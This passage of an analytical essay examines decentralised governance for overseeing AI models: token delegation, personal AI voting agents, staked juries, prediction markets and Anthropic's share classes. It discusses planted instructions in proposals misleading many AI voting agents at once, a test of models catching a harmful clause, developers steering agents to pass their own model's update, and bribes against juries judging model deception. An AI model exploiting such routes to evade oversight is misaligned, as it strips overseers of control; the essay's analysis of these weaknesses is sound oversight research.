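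Wallets affiliated with a16z, an early investor in Uniswap, received about 2,700 to 3,500 times as many delegated votes as comparable wallets did. The size of that multiple means little, because the typical wallet had no delegated votes on most days, which puts the baseline close to zero. The researchers took their list of affiliates, which includes several university blockchain clubs, from a16z's page about its delegate programme, so many of the votes presumably came from a16z's tokens.

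Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that some delegation is "window dressing", in which an investor distributes its votes among friendly delegates to make the DAO look less centralised. Other holders who value decentralisation then give those delegates their votes too, which adds to the investor's influence. In eleven final votes where a16z took part, an affiliate opposed it only once. But large voters with no connection to a16z agreed with it about as often, so the voting record doesn't show whether a16z controls its affiliates or they simply agree with it. The affiliates' dependence on a16z is a better reason for concern. A delegate who gets most of their votes from one investor knows that the investor can take them back, so the investor may never need to give instructions.

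Merit seems to matter too. Wallets that had submitted a proposal received about 59 times as many votes as those that had not, and wallets whose proposals reached the final stage received about 101 times as many. Some of this difference may exist because having votes allowed wallets to submit proposals, since a final proposal required control of 2.5 million votes.

Holders can take their votes back, but apparently they seldom do. Bongaerts and colleagues found that the number of votes delegates held did not change significantly during votes, and they compare delegations to long-term appointments. The counts in *Fairness in Token Delegation* also suggest that holders rarely switch. By June 2025, Uniswap's software had recorded 56,695 choices of a delegate, including people who chose themselves, and the study's delegation map had 49,635 links. If the map shows current delegations, at most 12%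 of those choices changed an earlier one. The same calculation for ENS gives at most 4%.

### Delegating a veto or a flag over AI

The case for delegation is strongest when most voters know too little to beat a coin toss. If eleven voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 25% of the time, whereas an expert they delegate to might be right 70% of the time. Adding more such voters makes the majority even less accurate. Even on the simple task in the dot experiment, 9% to 12% of participants were wrong more often than right over 120 attempts. A polished but misleading safety report could make most of the people voting on an AI model more likely to be wrong than right.

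Shared errors also weaken the case for large electorates. Suppose voters rely on the developer's safety report, which is accurate 80% of the time. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the report is accurate and 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each is still right 60% of the time on average, and a majority vote of eleven is right 74% of the time, almost as often as before. But a majority vote of a million would be right only 80% of the time, because most voters would be wrong whenever the report was misleading. A delegate who tested the model independently and was right 85% of the time would do better than the million voters, but one who relied on the same report would add little.

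Independence also matters among delegates. In the invented DAO, six delegates hold 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10% of the votes cast. If all six vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the result is right about 82% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss. If the other five follow the largest, the result is right 70% of the time. *Fairness in Token Delegation* cites research by Fang and colleagues which found that people become more engaged when others delegate to them, but also tend to follow the majority.

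A delegate's average record can be a poor guide to whether delegation improves decisions when voters share the delegate's errors. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, imagine a delegate who is always right when a public report is accurate but right only 40% of the time when it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally likely, the delegate is right 70% of the time. Everyone else is right 60% of the time, whether or not the report is accurate. In a large electorate, direct voting is almost certain to give the right answer, so delegating to the more accurate individual makes the decision worse. If somebody can make sure the report is misleading, as a developer that writes its own safety report may be able to do, delegation gives the right answer only 40% of the time.

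The same paper has an example where delegation prevents the group from failing. Half of the voters are always right when the report is accurate but only 30% of the time when it misleads, an average of 65%. The other half are right 60% of the time in both cases. Direct voting fails whenever the report is misleading. If each member of the first half delegates to a different member of the second, the group is almost always right, even though every delegated vote went to someone with a worse average record. Holders of an AI veto would therefore need to know how delegates perform when the public evidence is misleading, which they couldn't learn from a record based only on accurate reports.

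In the invented DAO, delegations become final at the snapshot, before voting begins. If an outside audit appears on the third day and a delegate ignores it, the holders can take their votes back only for the next decision. Gölz and colleagues similarly worry that a bribed delegate could do serious damage before delegators notice suspicious behaviour and withdraw their votes.

A flag needs different treatment from a veto because its purpose is to bring up problems that most people have missed. Suppose each of eleven members has a 20% chance of spotting a hidden danger, and any one of them can raise the alarm. The chance that at least one does is 91%. If they leave the job to a delegate who would spot it half the time, the chance is 50%. Keeping all eleven also produces more false alarms. If each member wrongly objects to 5% of safe updates, at least one of the eleven will object to 43% of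 them, compared with 5% for a delegate with the same error rate. But these false alarms do less harm than mistaken vetoes, because they lead only to an investigation instead of stopping a useful product. Holders could therefore delegate their votes on a veto and still keep the right to raise a flag themselves.

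## What changes when the delegate is itself an AI?

Human delegates save token holders the work of reading proposals, but they also concentrate power in a few hands. In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each holder a personal AI agent that votes as the holder would, to save that work without concentrating power (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*).

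### A voting agent for every holder

Buterin thinks the main problem with DAOs is a shortage of attention. They face thousands of decisions in many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to become expert in even one. A month earlier, he had said that members who are asked to decide something every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest, The Block reported. Delegating to another person relieves members of the work but leaves them little say afterward.

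The personal agent, or "steward", would be a language model trained on its owner's messages and stated values. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* says it would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to its owner. The steward would run in a secure environment that keeps the owner's private data off the public blockchain. Cryptographic proofs would show that each vote came from an eligible holder without revealing the holder's identity or vote, which is meant to prevent bribery and coercion. Buterin contrasts this with letting a single AI govern, which he thinks would produce "slop" while AI is weak and be "doom-maximizing" once it is strong.

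The plan depends heavily on how often the agent refers a proposal back to its owner. If a DAO votes on 1,000 proposals a year and the agent refers 5% of them, the owner gets about one a week, and Buterin expects people to lose interest at that pace. If the agent refers far fewer, it decides more of the questions that matter.

It is hard to say how many AI agents already cast real votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five AI systems for DAO governance and found none running in a live DAO with real stakes. Members of the Arbitrum DAO were discussing personalised voting agents as early as 2024. Informal use leaves no trace, because a delegate who asks a chatbot how to vote and then signs the ballot looks like any other delegate. The available evidence comes from tests on old or altered proposals.

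### Agreement with past votes

The largest of these tests, *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), had an AI agent decide how it would vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is now far behind the best. For each proposal, software collected the text, the tone of the forum comments, how the voting progressed, and what happened to token prices and deposits after similar proposals. The model was told to choose the option that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth" and explain its choice.

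The agent's choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. On a typical proposal, the agent agreed with about 91% of the tokens voted and 91% of the individual voters. It could see the voting so far, but without that information or the forum discussion, it still matched 91.7% of outcomes.

The comparison with human voters makes the agent look better than it should, because the human figure is an average over people and the agent's is an average over proposals. Capponi and colleagues also report human agreement by proposal type, which works out to about 88% overall.

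Most of the votes were also easy to predict. In the median vote, the winning option had 99% of the tokens. The agent matched only 54.2% of the 156 contested votes, in which the winner had 60% or less. Among the contested votes with two options, it matched 58.1%, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. A program that voted yes to everything might have done well across the full set, but Capponi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

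Even a perfect score would not show good judgement, because a token-weighted outcome is whatever the largest voters wanted. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues examined, two delegates could decide every vote, so an agent could score well by predicting those two without understanding any proposal. At BonkDAO, a vote to give an attacker $20 million would also have been scored as correct.

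One encouraging sign for Buterin's plan is that, in contested votes, the agent agreed with 67% of individual voters but only 45% when votes are weighted by tokens. Capponi and colleagues think it tends to be closer to ordinary voters than to large holders when the two disagree.

Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the token's price rose around the time of the vote. In three of four proposal categories, it rose after 46% to 52% of the agent's choices, about as often as after the DAOs' actual decisions. In the smallest category, with 71 proposals, it rose after 32% of the agent's choices and 47% of the actual ones. They take the overall similarity as evidence that the agent's decisions make economic sense. But the agent and the voters chose the same option in more than 90% of cases, so the price movements were bound to be similar. A few days of price data would also be of little use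 for judging an AI safety decision, where the harm may take months to appear.

### Catching a harmful clause

A better test uses proposals for which the right answer is known in advance. Rizvi built such a test in *The Cognitive Penalty* (April 2026) to find out whether a small model could strike down proposals that violate a DAO's constitution. Rizvi chose Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model that runs on consumer hardware, because a DAO that uses a company's online model has to trust that company.

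The test used ten proposals that had passed in the Optimism DAO, copies of the same ten with a harmful clause added, and one disputed plan to buy back tokens. The clause, worded as a "sustainability" measure, let a foundation take tokens from holders who had not voted for six months. The model judged each proposal 20 times with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 20 times with it on, for a total of 840 runs.

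| Result | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine proposals upheld | 100% | 75.5% |
| Altered proposals struck down | 100% | 68.5% |
| Runs with no valid verdict | 0% | 26.7% |
| Consistency across repeated runs | 100% | 72.6% |
| Average time per run | 12.8 seconds | 226.4 seconds |

Rizvi's conclusion that small models should do this job without reasoning is more general than the results support. Nearly all the failures were missing verdicts, and when the reasoning model gave a verdict on the genuine and altered proposals, it was right in 288 of 291 runs. Some runs may have failed only because they reached the output length limit, so a higher limit or a second attempt might have fixed them.

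All ten altered proposals contained the same clause, so the perfect score without reasoning (200 correct rulings) shows that the model reliably recognises that clause. But an attacker would write a different one and could test it on the same model first.

The reasoning model accepted the harmful clause in three runs, with an average stated confidence of 0.950, compared with 0.946 when it correctly struck the clause down. Three runs are very few, but the result matters for Buterin's plan, in which an agent refers unclear questions to its owner. An agent that is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right would cast the bad vote without asking.

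### Many voters, one model

Blockchain software needs predictable decisions. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider contrasts rules that always produce the same result from the same inputs, such as a majority count, with less predictable decisions, such as a judge's. He had long assumed that online governance should rest on fixed rules, but progress in AI agents is making him reconsider, "quite reluctantly".

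Rizvi's model was completely predictable with its reasoning turned off. This helps when the model is an adjudicator running on many computers, because the computers have to agree on a ruling. But it is dangerous when copies of the model vote, because a clause that misleads one copy will probably mislead them all.

Suppose 5,000 people hold equal numbers of tokens in the DAO with a veto over model updates, and all of them use personal agents. None of them has bought or borrowed tokens, or delegated any to another person. One company's model runs 70% of the agents, a second company's runs 20%, and a third's runs 10%. Counted by account, voting power looks almost perfectly dispersed, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.0002 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 2,501. Counted by model, the index is 0.54 and the coefficient is 1.

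The agents would not all vote the same way, because their owners have different values. Those differences would matter most on questions such as which project to fund. A veto over an unsafe update depends more on how an agent reads the technical evidence, and agents that share a model are likely to misread it in the same way.

The company that provides the model could change many votes at once with an update, even by accident. Default instructions could have a similar effect, because many owners will never edit them. The agent in Capponi and colleagues' study had instructions to favour long-term growth. An agent with that default would judge a safety veto by its effect on the organisation's growth, whatever the agent's owner thinks about safety.

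A passage in a proposal that manipulates one model could also affect thousands of ballots, since every agent reads the same text. A lobbyist has to persuade human delegates one at a time. Buterin warned in a post quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) that when a single AI allocates funding, people will plant instructions for it wherever they can. He preferred an open market in which anyone can contribute a model, anyone can check the models' work, and a human jury can evaluate it.

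Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong about 10% of updates, independently, and all agents on the same model vote alike. If one model runs 70% of the agents, the DAO is wrong 10% of the time. If no model runs more than half, the DAO is wrong only when at least two models are, which happens 2.8% of the time. But the benefit shrinks when the models share errors. If half of each model's mistakes come from updates that mislead all three, the DAO is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

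Nothing in the plan for personal agents would stop holders from all choosing the most popular model. The plan's privacy rules would also make it hard for outsiders to tell that thousands of votes came from one model, because they couldn't see who voted or how.

Xia and colleagues see a similar danger when many people delegate to the same agent. One capable agent could collect votes through chains of delegation, and the DAO's decisions might then reflect the preferences of a few model operators. They describe collusion between agents to manipulate a vote as a "completely unexplored" threat.

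### Limiting the AI share of votes

Xia and colleagues propose a condition called "bounded influence", which limits the total voting power of AI agents to a fixed fraction, τ, of all voting power:

Σ w(a), over all AI voters a, ≤ τ × Σ w(p), over all participants p,

where w is the number of votes each one holds. They report that no current DAO enforces such a limit.

The condition is weaker than it seems if "all voting power" includes tokens that nobody uses. With τ at 20%, AI agents could hold 200,000 of the invented DAO's 1,000,000 tokens. Other holders usually vote with only about 100,000 tokens, so the agents could cast two-thirds of the votes and still stay within the limit. To keep them to 20% of the votes cast, the DAO would have to limit them to 25,000 tokens.

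Enforcing a limit on AI voters is a bigger problem, because the software receives only an account and a signature, which don't show whether a person or a program made the decision. Xia and colleagues explain that a limit would require a reliable way to distinguish AI voters from humans and to stop one operator from posing as many, and that no current standard guarantees this. Even proof that a human owns the account would not help if that human approves whatever a chatbot recommends.

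A limit on all AI votes would also conflict with Buterin's plan, under which agents would cast most of the votes for their owners. The limit would treat a thousand agents using a thousand different models the same as a thousand copies of one model, although the copies are much easier to manipulate. A separate limit for each model or provider would better address that risk.

### Is wider participation worth the shared errors?

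In the attack on Term Finance, the depositor who could have outvoted the attacker did nothing until after the theft. A personal AI agent that read the proposal's machine-readable instructions might have noticed the danger in time to stop it. The depositor lacked only attention, which AI can supply at low cost.

With higher turnout, a developer would also have to spend much more to buy enough votes to defeat a veto. But if most agents use the same model, finding wording that misleads it could cost far less than buying votes.

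Giving many AI agents the power to raise a flag would help less than giving it to as many independent people. Eleven people who look independently are much more likely than one to spot a hidden danger, but eleven copies of a model that notice and miss the same things are no more likely to spot it than one copy.

It is also unclear who would answer for an AI delegate's bad vote. Holders can question a human delegate and move their votes to someone else. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues argue in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) that AI decisions are largely opaque and can't be attributed to any accountable person or organisation. Xia and colleagues find that no current framework settles whether the model's developer, the agent's operator or the DAO is liable when an agent's vote causes financial harm.

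The conflict of interest would be greatest if agents voted on the oversight of their own model family. Suppose token holders must review a new version of the model that runs most of their agents. The developer would then supply both the new version and the software that decides whether to block it. It could favour the new version by changing the agents' default instructions, without buying any tokens.

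Shared errors would be a problem even if the developer were honest. If the current and new versions share a gap in their training data that leaves the current version unable to recognise some kind of dangerous output, the agents may miss the flaw and pass the update, even if the model has no tendency to protect its successor. Neither Capponi and colleagues nor Rizvi tested such a case, so the size of the effect is unknown.

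A DAO could require agents to leave these votes to their owners, or to use a model from another company. It would then need to know which model produced each vote. Xia and colleagues cite a system that can prove this mathematically for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it takes 150 seconds per output token (a word fragment), so a 200-token explanation of a vote would take more than eight hours. Secure hardware is much faster and companies already use it, but holders would have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack Intel's version. If the model is proprietary, the DAO would probably also need the cooperation of the developer whose update it was reviewing.

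## Can people with money at stake judge AI behaviour truthfully?

Token holders who vote on a veto decide what should happen to a model, but other oversight questions concern what a model has already done, such as whether it deceived a user. Several blockchain services settle disputes about facts by paying strangers to judge them and fining those in the minority. Nobody designed these services for AI, but they have ruled on thousands of disputes, mostly about bets.

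### How a staked jury works

Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, is one of the best-known examples. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, imagine an entrepreneur who refuses to pay a programmer for a poor website. People who want to judge such cases lock up Kleros tokens in a court for website disputes. Software picks three of them at random, with better odds for those who lock up more tokens. The three read the evidence and submit scrambled votes so that nobody can copy them. Once all three have revealed their votes, the software pays the party the majority chose.

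Jurors who voted with the final ruling share the fees and whatever the others forfeit. Suppose three jurors each risk $50, and the fee is $20 per juror. If all three agree, each earns $20. If they split two to one, the minority juror loses $50 and the other two share $110.

The payments also have to make reading the evidence worthwhile. Suppose a careful juror picks the winning answer with probability p. With M jurors, a fee f, an amount at risk D and effort that costs e, Lesaege and colleagues put a careful juror's expected profit at

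(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) − D − e.

Someone who guesses, and picks the winning answer with probability t, can expect

(t/p)(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) − D.

The table uses the same fee and stake, and assumes that effort costs $10, a guess wins half the time and the other two jurors are careful.

| Careful juror picks the winning answer | Profit from care | Profit from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | $9.99 | −$13.16 |
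| 80% of the time | $9.44 | −$6.60 |
| 55% of the time | $3.62 | $7.84 |

Jurors earn more by judging carefully than by guessing when the question is clear, but guessing earns twice as much when even careful jurors are barely more accurate than a coin toss. Raising the fee to $50 and the amount at risk to $300 would make careful judging more profitable again, but a careful juror would then lose $300 in 45% of cases.

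A party who dislikes the ruling can pay to appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so panels grow from 3 to 7, 15 and 31. The last panel's ruling determines who gets paid in every earlier round. A juror in the first round therefore does best by predicting what a larger group will eventually decide.

### Why jurors might not agree on the truth

The theory behind these juries comes from Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In his best-known example, people have to choose where to meet a stranger in New York. Lesaege and colleagues say the usual answer is Grand Central Terminal at noon, while Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, says it is Times Square at noon. If jurors are asked whether it rained in Paris this morning, the truth is an obvious answer to coordinate on, because everyone can check it and no other answer stands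 out.

Hochgürtel objects that cases this clear rarely reach a jury, because the parties would settle. When no answer stands out, jurors may converge on a shared prejudice or a crude rule such as splitting the difference, and the software will reward them for it. Lesaege and colleagues reply that no court is always right, and that the system works if honest jurors gain more than they lose overall.

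But their mathematics supports part of Hochgürtel's case. They prove that under one version of a reward scheme planned for Kleros, jurors do best by ranking answers by how likely each is to win. That ranking matches the truth only if jurors expect one another to look for the truth. A juror who finds a flaw in an AI model that the others have missed should expect to lose money for reporting it, as a Bittensor validator does, unless an appeal is likely to reveal the flaw.

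### A bribe that costs nothing

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Buterin describes a way to corrupt such a jury for free, which he credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose 101 jurors must decide whether a model deceived its user, and the true answer is yes. Jurors who vote with the majority get $10 each (P), and the rest get nothing. The model's developer promises $11 (P plus a small extra, epsilon) to everyone who votes "no", but only if "yes" wins.

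| Juror's vote | If "yes" wins | If "no" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $10 | $0 |
| No, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| No, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting no pay more, however the other jurors vote. Jurors who care only about money all vote no, so "no" wins and the developer owes nothing. They don't need to believe the bribe will work, because the developer bears the risk that it fails. The developer only has to prove that it has $550, enough to pay the largest possible losing side of 50 jurors.

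Larger deposits increase the amount the developer has to promise. If minority jurors also forfeit $50, the developer has to offer $61 each and show that it has $3,050, but it still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds.

A consumer group could counter the developer's bribe by promising $11 to everyone who votes yes and loses. Neither vote would then always be better for a juror, and whichever side backed the losing answer would have to pay. This requires someone willing to match the developer's offer. Buterin also considers a pact in which 51% of jurors vote for the truth and 49% against, so that the group collects both the reward and the bribe. The pact would fail because each juror in the 51% would earn more by switching.

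Appeals are a stronger defence. Suppose six of seven jurors take a bribe, and a later panel overturns their ruling. Under the Kleros rules, if each juror has a $20 fee and a $50 stake, the one honest juror collects all the fees and forfeited stakes in that round, or $440. The briber would therefore have to promise each juror more than $490 to cover both that payout and the juror's own lost stake. Kleros's instructions also name this attack and tell jurors in its highest court to look for signs of bribery in the earlier rounds. However, Buterin points out that a briber who is sure to corrupt the final round, however distant, can corrupt every earlier one, since jurors vote according to how they expect the final round to go.

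Appeals in Kleros don't help against someone who owns most of a court's stake. Kleros can draw the same juror more than once, so a person with 60% of the stake has about a 65% chance of filling most seats on a panel of three. If appeals enlarge the panel to 31, the chance rises to about 87%.

The last resort is a fork, which splits the token into two versions, one for each ruling. *Augur* (2015) describes this for a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Token holders move to the version whose ruling they think is true, and if most users follow them, an attacker is left with tokens in a system that few people use. Both versions of a ledger can keep running, but the developer can't both release a model and withhold it, so somebody outside the jury would have to choose which version the developer's release system follows.

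A 2024 survey, *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach*, classifies the P plus epsilon bribe as theoretical. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has survived with a similar weakness, perhaps because enough participants are honest. UMA, which has more money depending on it than Kleros does, has had more ordinary problems.

### How UMA settles bets

UMA decides disputed bets for Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750 according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands. An objector must post an equal bond. On Polymarket, a first objection usually restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote of people who have staked UMA's token.

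According to UMA, voters have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. An answer needs the votes of 65% of all staked tokens to win. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose part of their stake to those who chose the winning one. Withdrawing a stake takes a week, so that attackers would still hold their tokens if a false ruling made their price fall.

UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) traced 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket and found 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a wrong answer that nobody challenges counts as a success. Measuring accuracy would require independently checking a sample of the answers.

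Most votes also concern an easy question. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Voters ruled that it was too early to answer in 54% of them, yes in 25% and no in 19%. A good record on premature answers would be weak evidence of how UMA handles a hard case.

AI models often agree with the final results of disputed Polymarket questions. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 of these questions to five now-outdated language models with web search. The models matched the final result 71% to 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that either the models or the voters were right, since both could read the same news. The sample also appears to include questions that settled after a second proposal, without any vote. The models were much worse at predicting from a question's wording whether it would end in a dispute.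 The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so better drafting may not prevent many disputes.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. About $7 million had changed hands. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reported that the market's estimated probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although Ukraine had not agreed to anything.

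ForkLog reports that one large holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* focuses on a single account with about 1.3 million tokens and says nobody involved seems to have made much money. The two reports conflict on who was responsible, and neither establishes a motive.

Even 25% of the votes could not have decided the result alone, because "Yes" needed 65% and at least 40% must have come from other voters. Some may have misread the rules, and others may have expected the large holder to win and wanted to avoid a fine. UMA keeps votes secret until everyone has committed, but a holder can still announce a vote in advance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to back the truth once large holders have visibly taken the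 other side.

Polymarket accepted that the market had settled too soon, but it let the result stand and refused refunds, according to Cryptonewz (2025). It promised clearer rules.

A newer version of UMA's oracle can restrict who proposes an answer. This should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* says the company behind UMA has paused the governance reforms it promised.

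Polymarket also publishes clarifications of its questions, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 written by the questions' creators. Of those that could be matched exactly to a request, 83% came after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. A clarification can fix a badly worded question, but it also lets the creator adjust the standard when the facts are already emerging. That power would be valuable to a developer who wrote the questions about its own model.

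### Judges with a bet on the case

Five wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes in late 2025, according to *SoK*, and 13 together held more than the 65% needed to win. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, as reported by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. These votes matter more as disputes increase. UMA settled 230 contracts with over $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money.

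*Strange Judges*, a newsletter article about the investigation, describes a committee that casts about 8% of the votes on behalf of other holders. The committee dismissed a member known as Scout after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly betting on disputes while voting on them. Scout also argued that voters with no money on the result spend "five minutes max" on research.

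Scout may be right about effort, but a stake rewards bettors for researching how to win their bet. That is the same as researching the truth only if they are willing to vote against their own position. A juror who owned shares in an AI developer would have a similar conflict.

UMA's fines don't deter a corrupt majority, because only the losing side pays them. The majority's main risk is a fall in the price of the tokens it holds. For 3,029 disputed markets, Liu and colleagues compared the value of the stake needed to control the vote with the possible gain from a false ruling. The gain was larger in 24 of them. That is under 1%, but these are the markets where an attack would pay best. The comparison also covers only bets on Polymarket, and *Augur* points out that nobody can know how much people have bet elsewhere on the same answer. A developer's profit from a favourable ruling would be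 just as hard to know.

Liu and colleagues propose a trusted second tier of reviewers who could overrule the vote and fine a dishonest majority. This would fix the main weakness, but it would return final authority to a body chosen in some other way. They also calculate that if checking an answer costs a juror $4, about 20 minutes' work at $12 an hour, a total reward of $480 would pay jurors enough in 99% of the markets that the available stake could secure.

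Checking an AI model takes longer. If each juror needed a day of expert work worth $800, and rewards rose in proportion, the equivalent figure would be about $96,000 per dispute.

### Letting a market decide

Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, uses prices instead of votes to choose a policy. Participants bet on what would happen if an organisation adopted the policy, and the organisation adopts it if the prices are favourable. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that if the policy isn't adopted, the market closes because nobody can find out what would have happened. Traders then get their money back.

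Suppose a DAO must decide whether to allow a model update. It opens a market in contracts that pay $1 if a panel confirms within a year that the updated model seriously deceived users. The DAO will allow the update only if the price is below 10 cents. Well-informed traders put the risk at 12%, so the price is 12 cents and the DAO blocks the update.

The developer could sell contracts until the price fell to 4 cents. Hanson argues that a manipulator loses money this way, because anyone who knows the true risk can buy a contract worth 12 cents for 4. Manipulation therefore attracts informed traders and may even make prices more accurate.

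Whether market prices accurately reflect an AI's risk depends on how much money the informed traders have. If the developer gains $5 million from a release, it can sell up to 62.5 million contracts at an expected loss of 8 cents each to make the risk look lower before its losses cancel out the gain. Buyers would need $2.5 million to take them all. The people who know most about the risk may work for the developer, which can forbid them to trade.

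The refund rule weakens Hanson's argument further. If informed traders push the price back above 10 cents, the DAO blocks the update and cancels their trades, so they earn nothing for stopping it. The developer also gets its money back, so a failed attempt costs it only the temporary use of that money.

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has made decisions with markets since 2023. For each proposal, its token trades in two markets, one that counts only if the proposal passes and one that counts only if it fails, and MetaDAO compares the prices. MetaDAO has shown that software can run such a system, but nobody can check directly whether the market chose well, because nobody sees what the token would have been worth under the rejected option. A DAO that used this method for decisions about AI would also be measuring the effect on its own token's price, which may not reflect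 harm to anyone else.

Some traders can change the outcome they are betting on. Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this problem mathematically in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of it in very short-term bets on an asset's price, where traders buy or sell the asset just before the bet settles. Someone who had bet that an AI would be confirmed to have deceived people could try to provoke it into doing so. A developer that had bet against this could settle complaints privately so that the panel never heard of them.

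Futarchy also needs that panel, because somebody still has to decide whether the model deceived its users, the same question the jury had to answer.

### "Did this model deceive its user?"

Suppose an AI financial assistant tells a customer that a fund has no exit fee when it does, and she takes the case to a staked jury. The jurors can easily agree that the statement was false, but deception usually means more than a mistake. Some jurors might want proof that the model had read the correct fee, while others might want proof that the developer had told it to promote the fund. Jurors who can't tell which standard the rest will use may judge only whether the statement was false, and every error would then count as deception.

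Polymarket's voters have struggled with easier words, such as "suit". In 2025 they had to decide whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn one when he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that more than $200 million in trading depended on the answer, and that the ruling of "no" caused a backlash. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their security guarantee, because it makes no sense to fine people for answering wrongly when a question has no right answer.

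Most of the evidence that would settle the customer's case is private. The developer holds the model's instructions, the documents it retrieved and any record of its reasoning. UMA says it can verify events only where there is "public, credible evidence" that voters can check for themselves. Software can prove that a log came from the developer's server but, as Allen and colleagues explain, it can't prove that the data is correct. The log might also leave something out.

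A court could show the logs to a few vetted jurors under a duty of confidentiality, but it would then be closer to an expert panel than an open jury. It could also rule against a developer that withholds the logs. Kleros already allows contracts under which a party loses by default if it fails to deposit its share of the fees.

Late evidence is a harder problem to fix. Another Polymarket bet, with about $85 million at stake, asked whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Liu and colleagues note that Strategy sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. The ruling was "no", and traders sued Polymarket. Similarly, evidence that a model deceived people could emerge months after a ruling, when the jurors have collected their rewards and withdrawn their stakes. A court could keep the stakes for a year in case new evidence appeared. At 10% interest, locking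 up $50 for that long would cost a juror $5, a quarter of the $20 fee. Keeping the stakes longer would not help if the deception was so successful that nobody ever complained.

A staked jury would do better with a narrower question, such as whether the assistant denied that there was a fee listed in a document the customer had given it. Anyone with the transcript and the document could check that in minutes, and the true answer would be the obvious one to agree on. Such a jury could be a cheap way to confirm flags about visible breaches of a published rule. But with a bond like UMA's, the customer would have to risk $750 to report an exit fee that might have cost her $40, so somebody else would probably have to put up the money.

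## Who holds the veto inside AI companies that depend on investors?

The chief executive normally decides whether to take a model off the market, even after a jury rules that it deceives people. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so anyone who buys enough shares can eventually control both the board and the chief executive. But shareholders almost never vote on a product, so one who wants to stop a release has to replace directors, who then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. By then, customers may have been using the model for months.

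Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their chains of command so that investors can't take control just by buying shares. But both companies need enormous sums from those investors, so the investors have influence beyond their shareholdings.

### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock that will exist after the sale.

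| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
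| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no equity and don't share in profits, Anthropic said when it announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The trust fills four of the company's seven board seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' special share normally decides the other three, so it and the trust's special share together determine the whole board.

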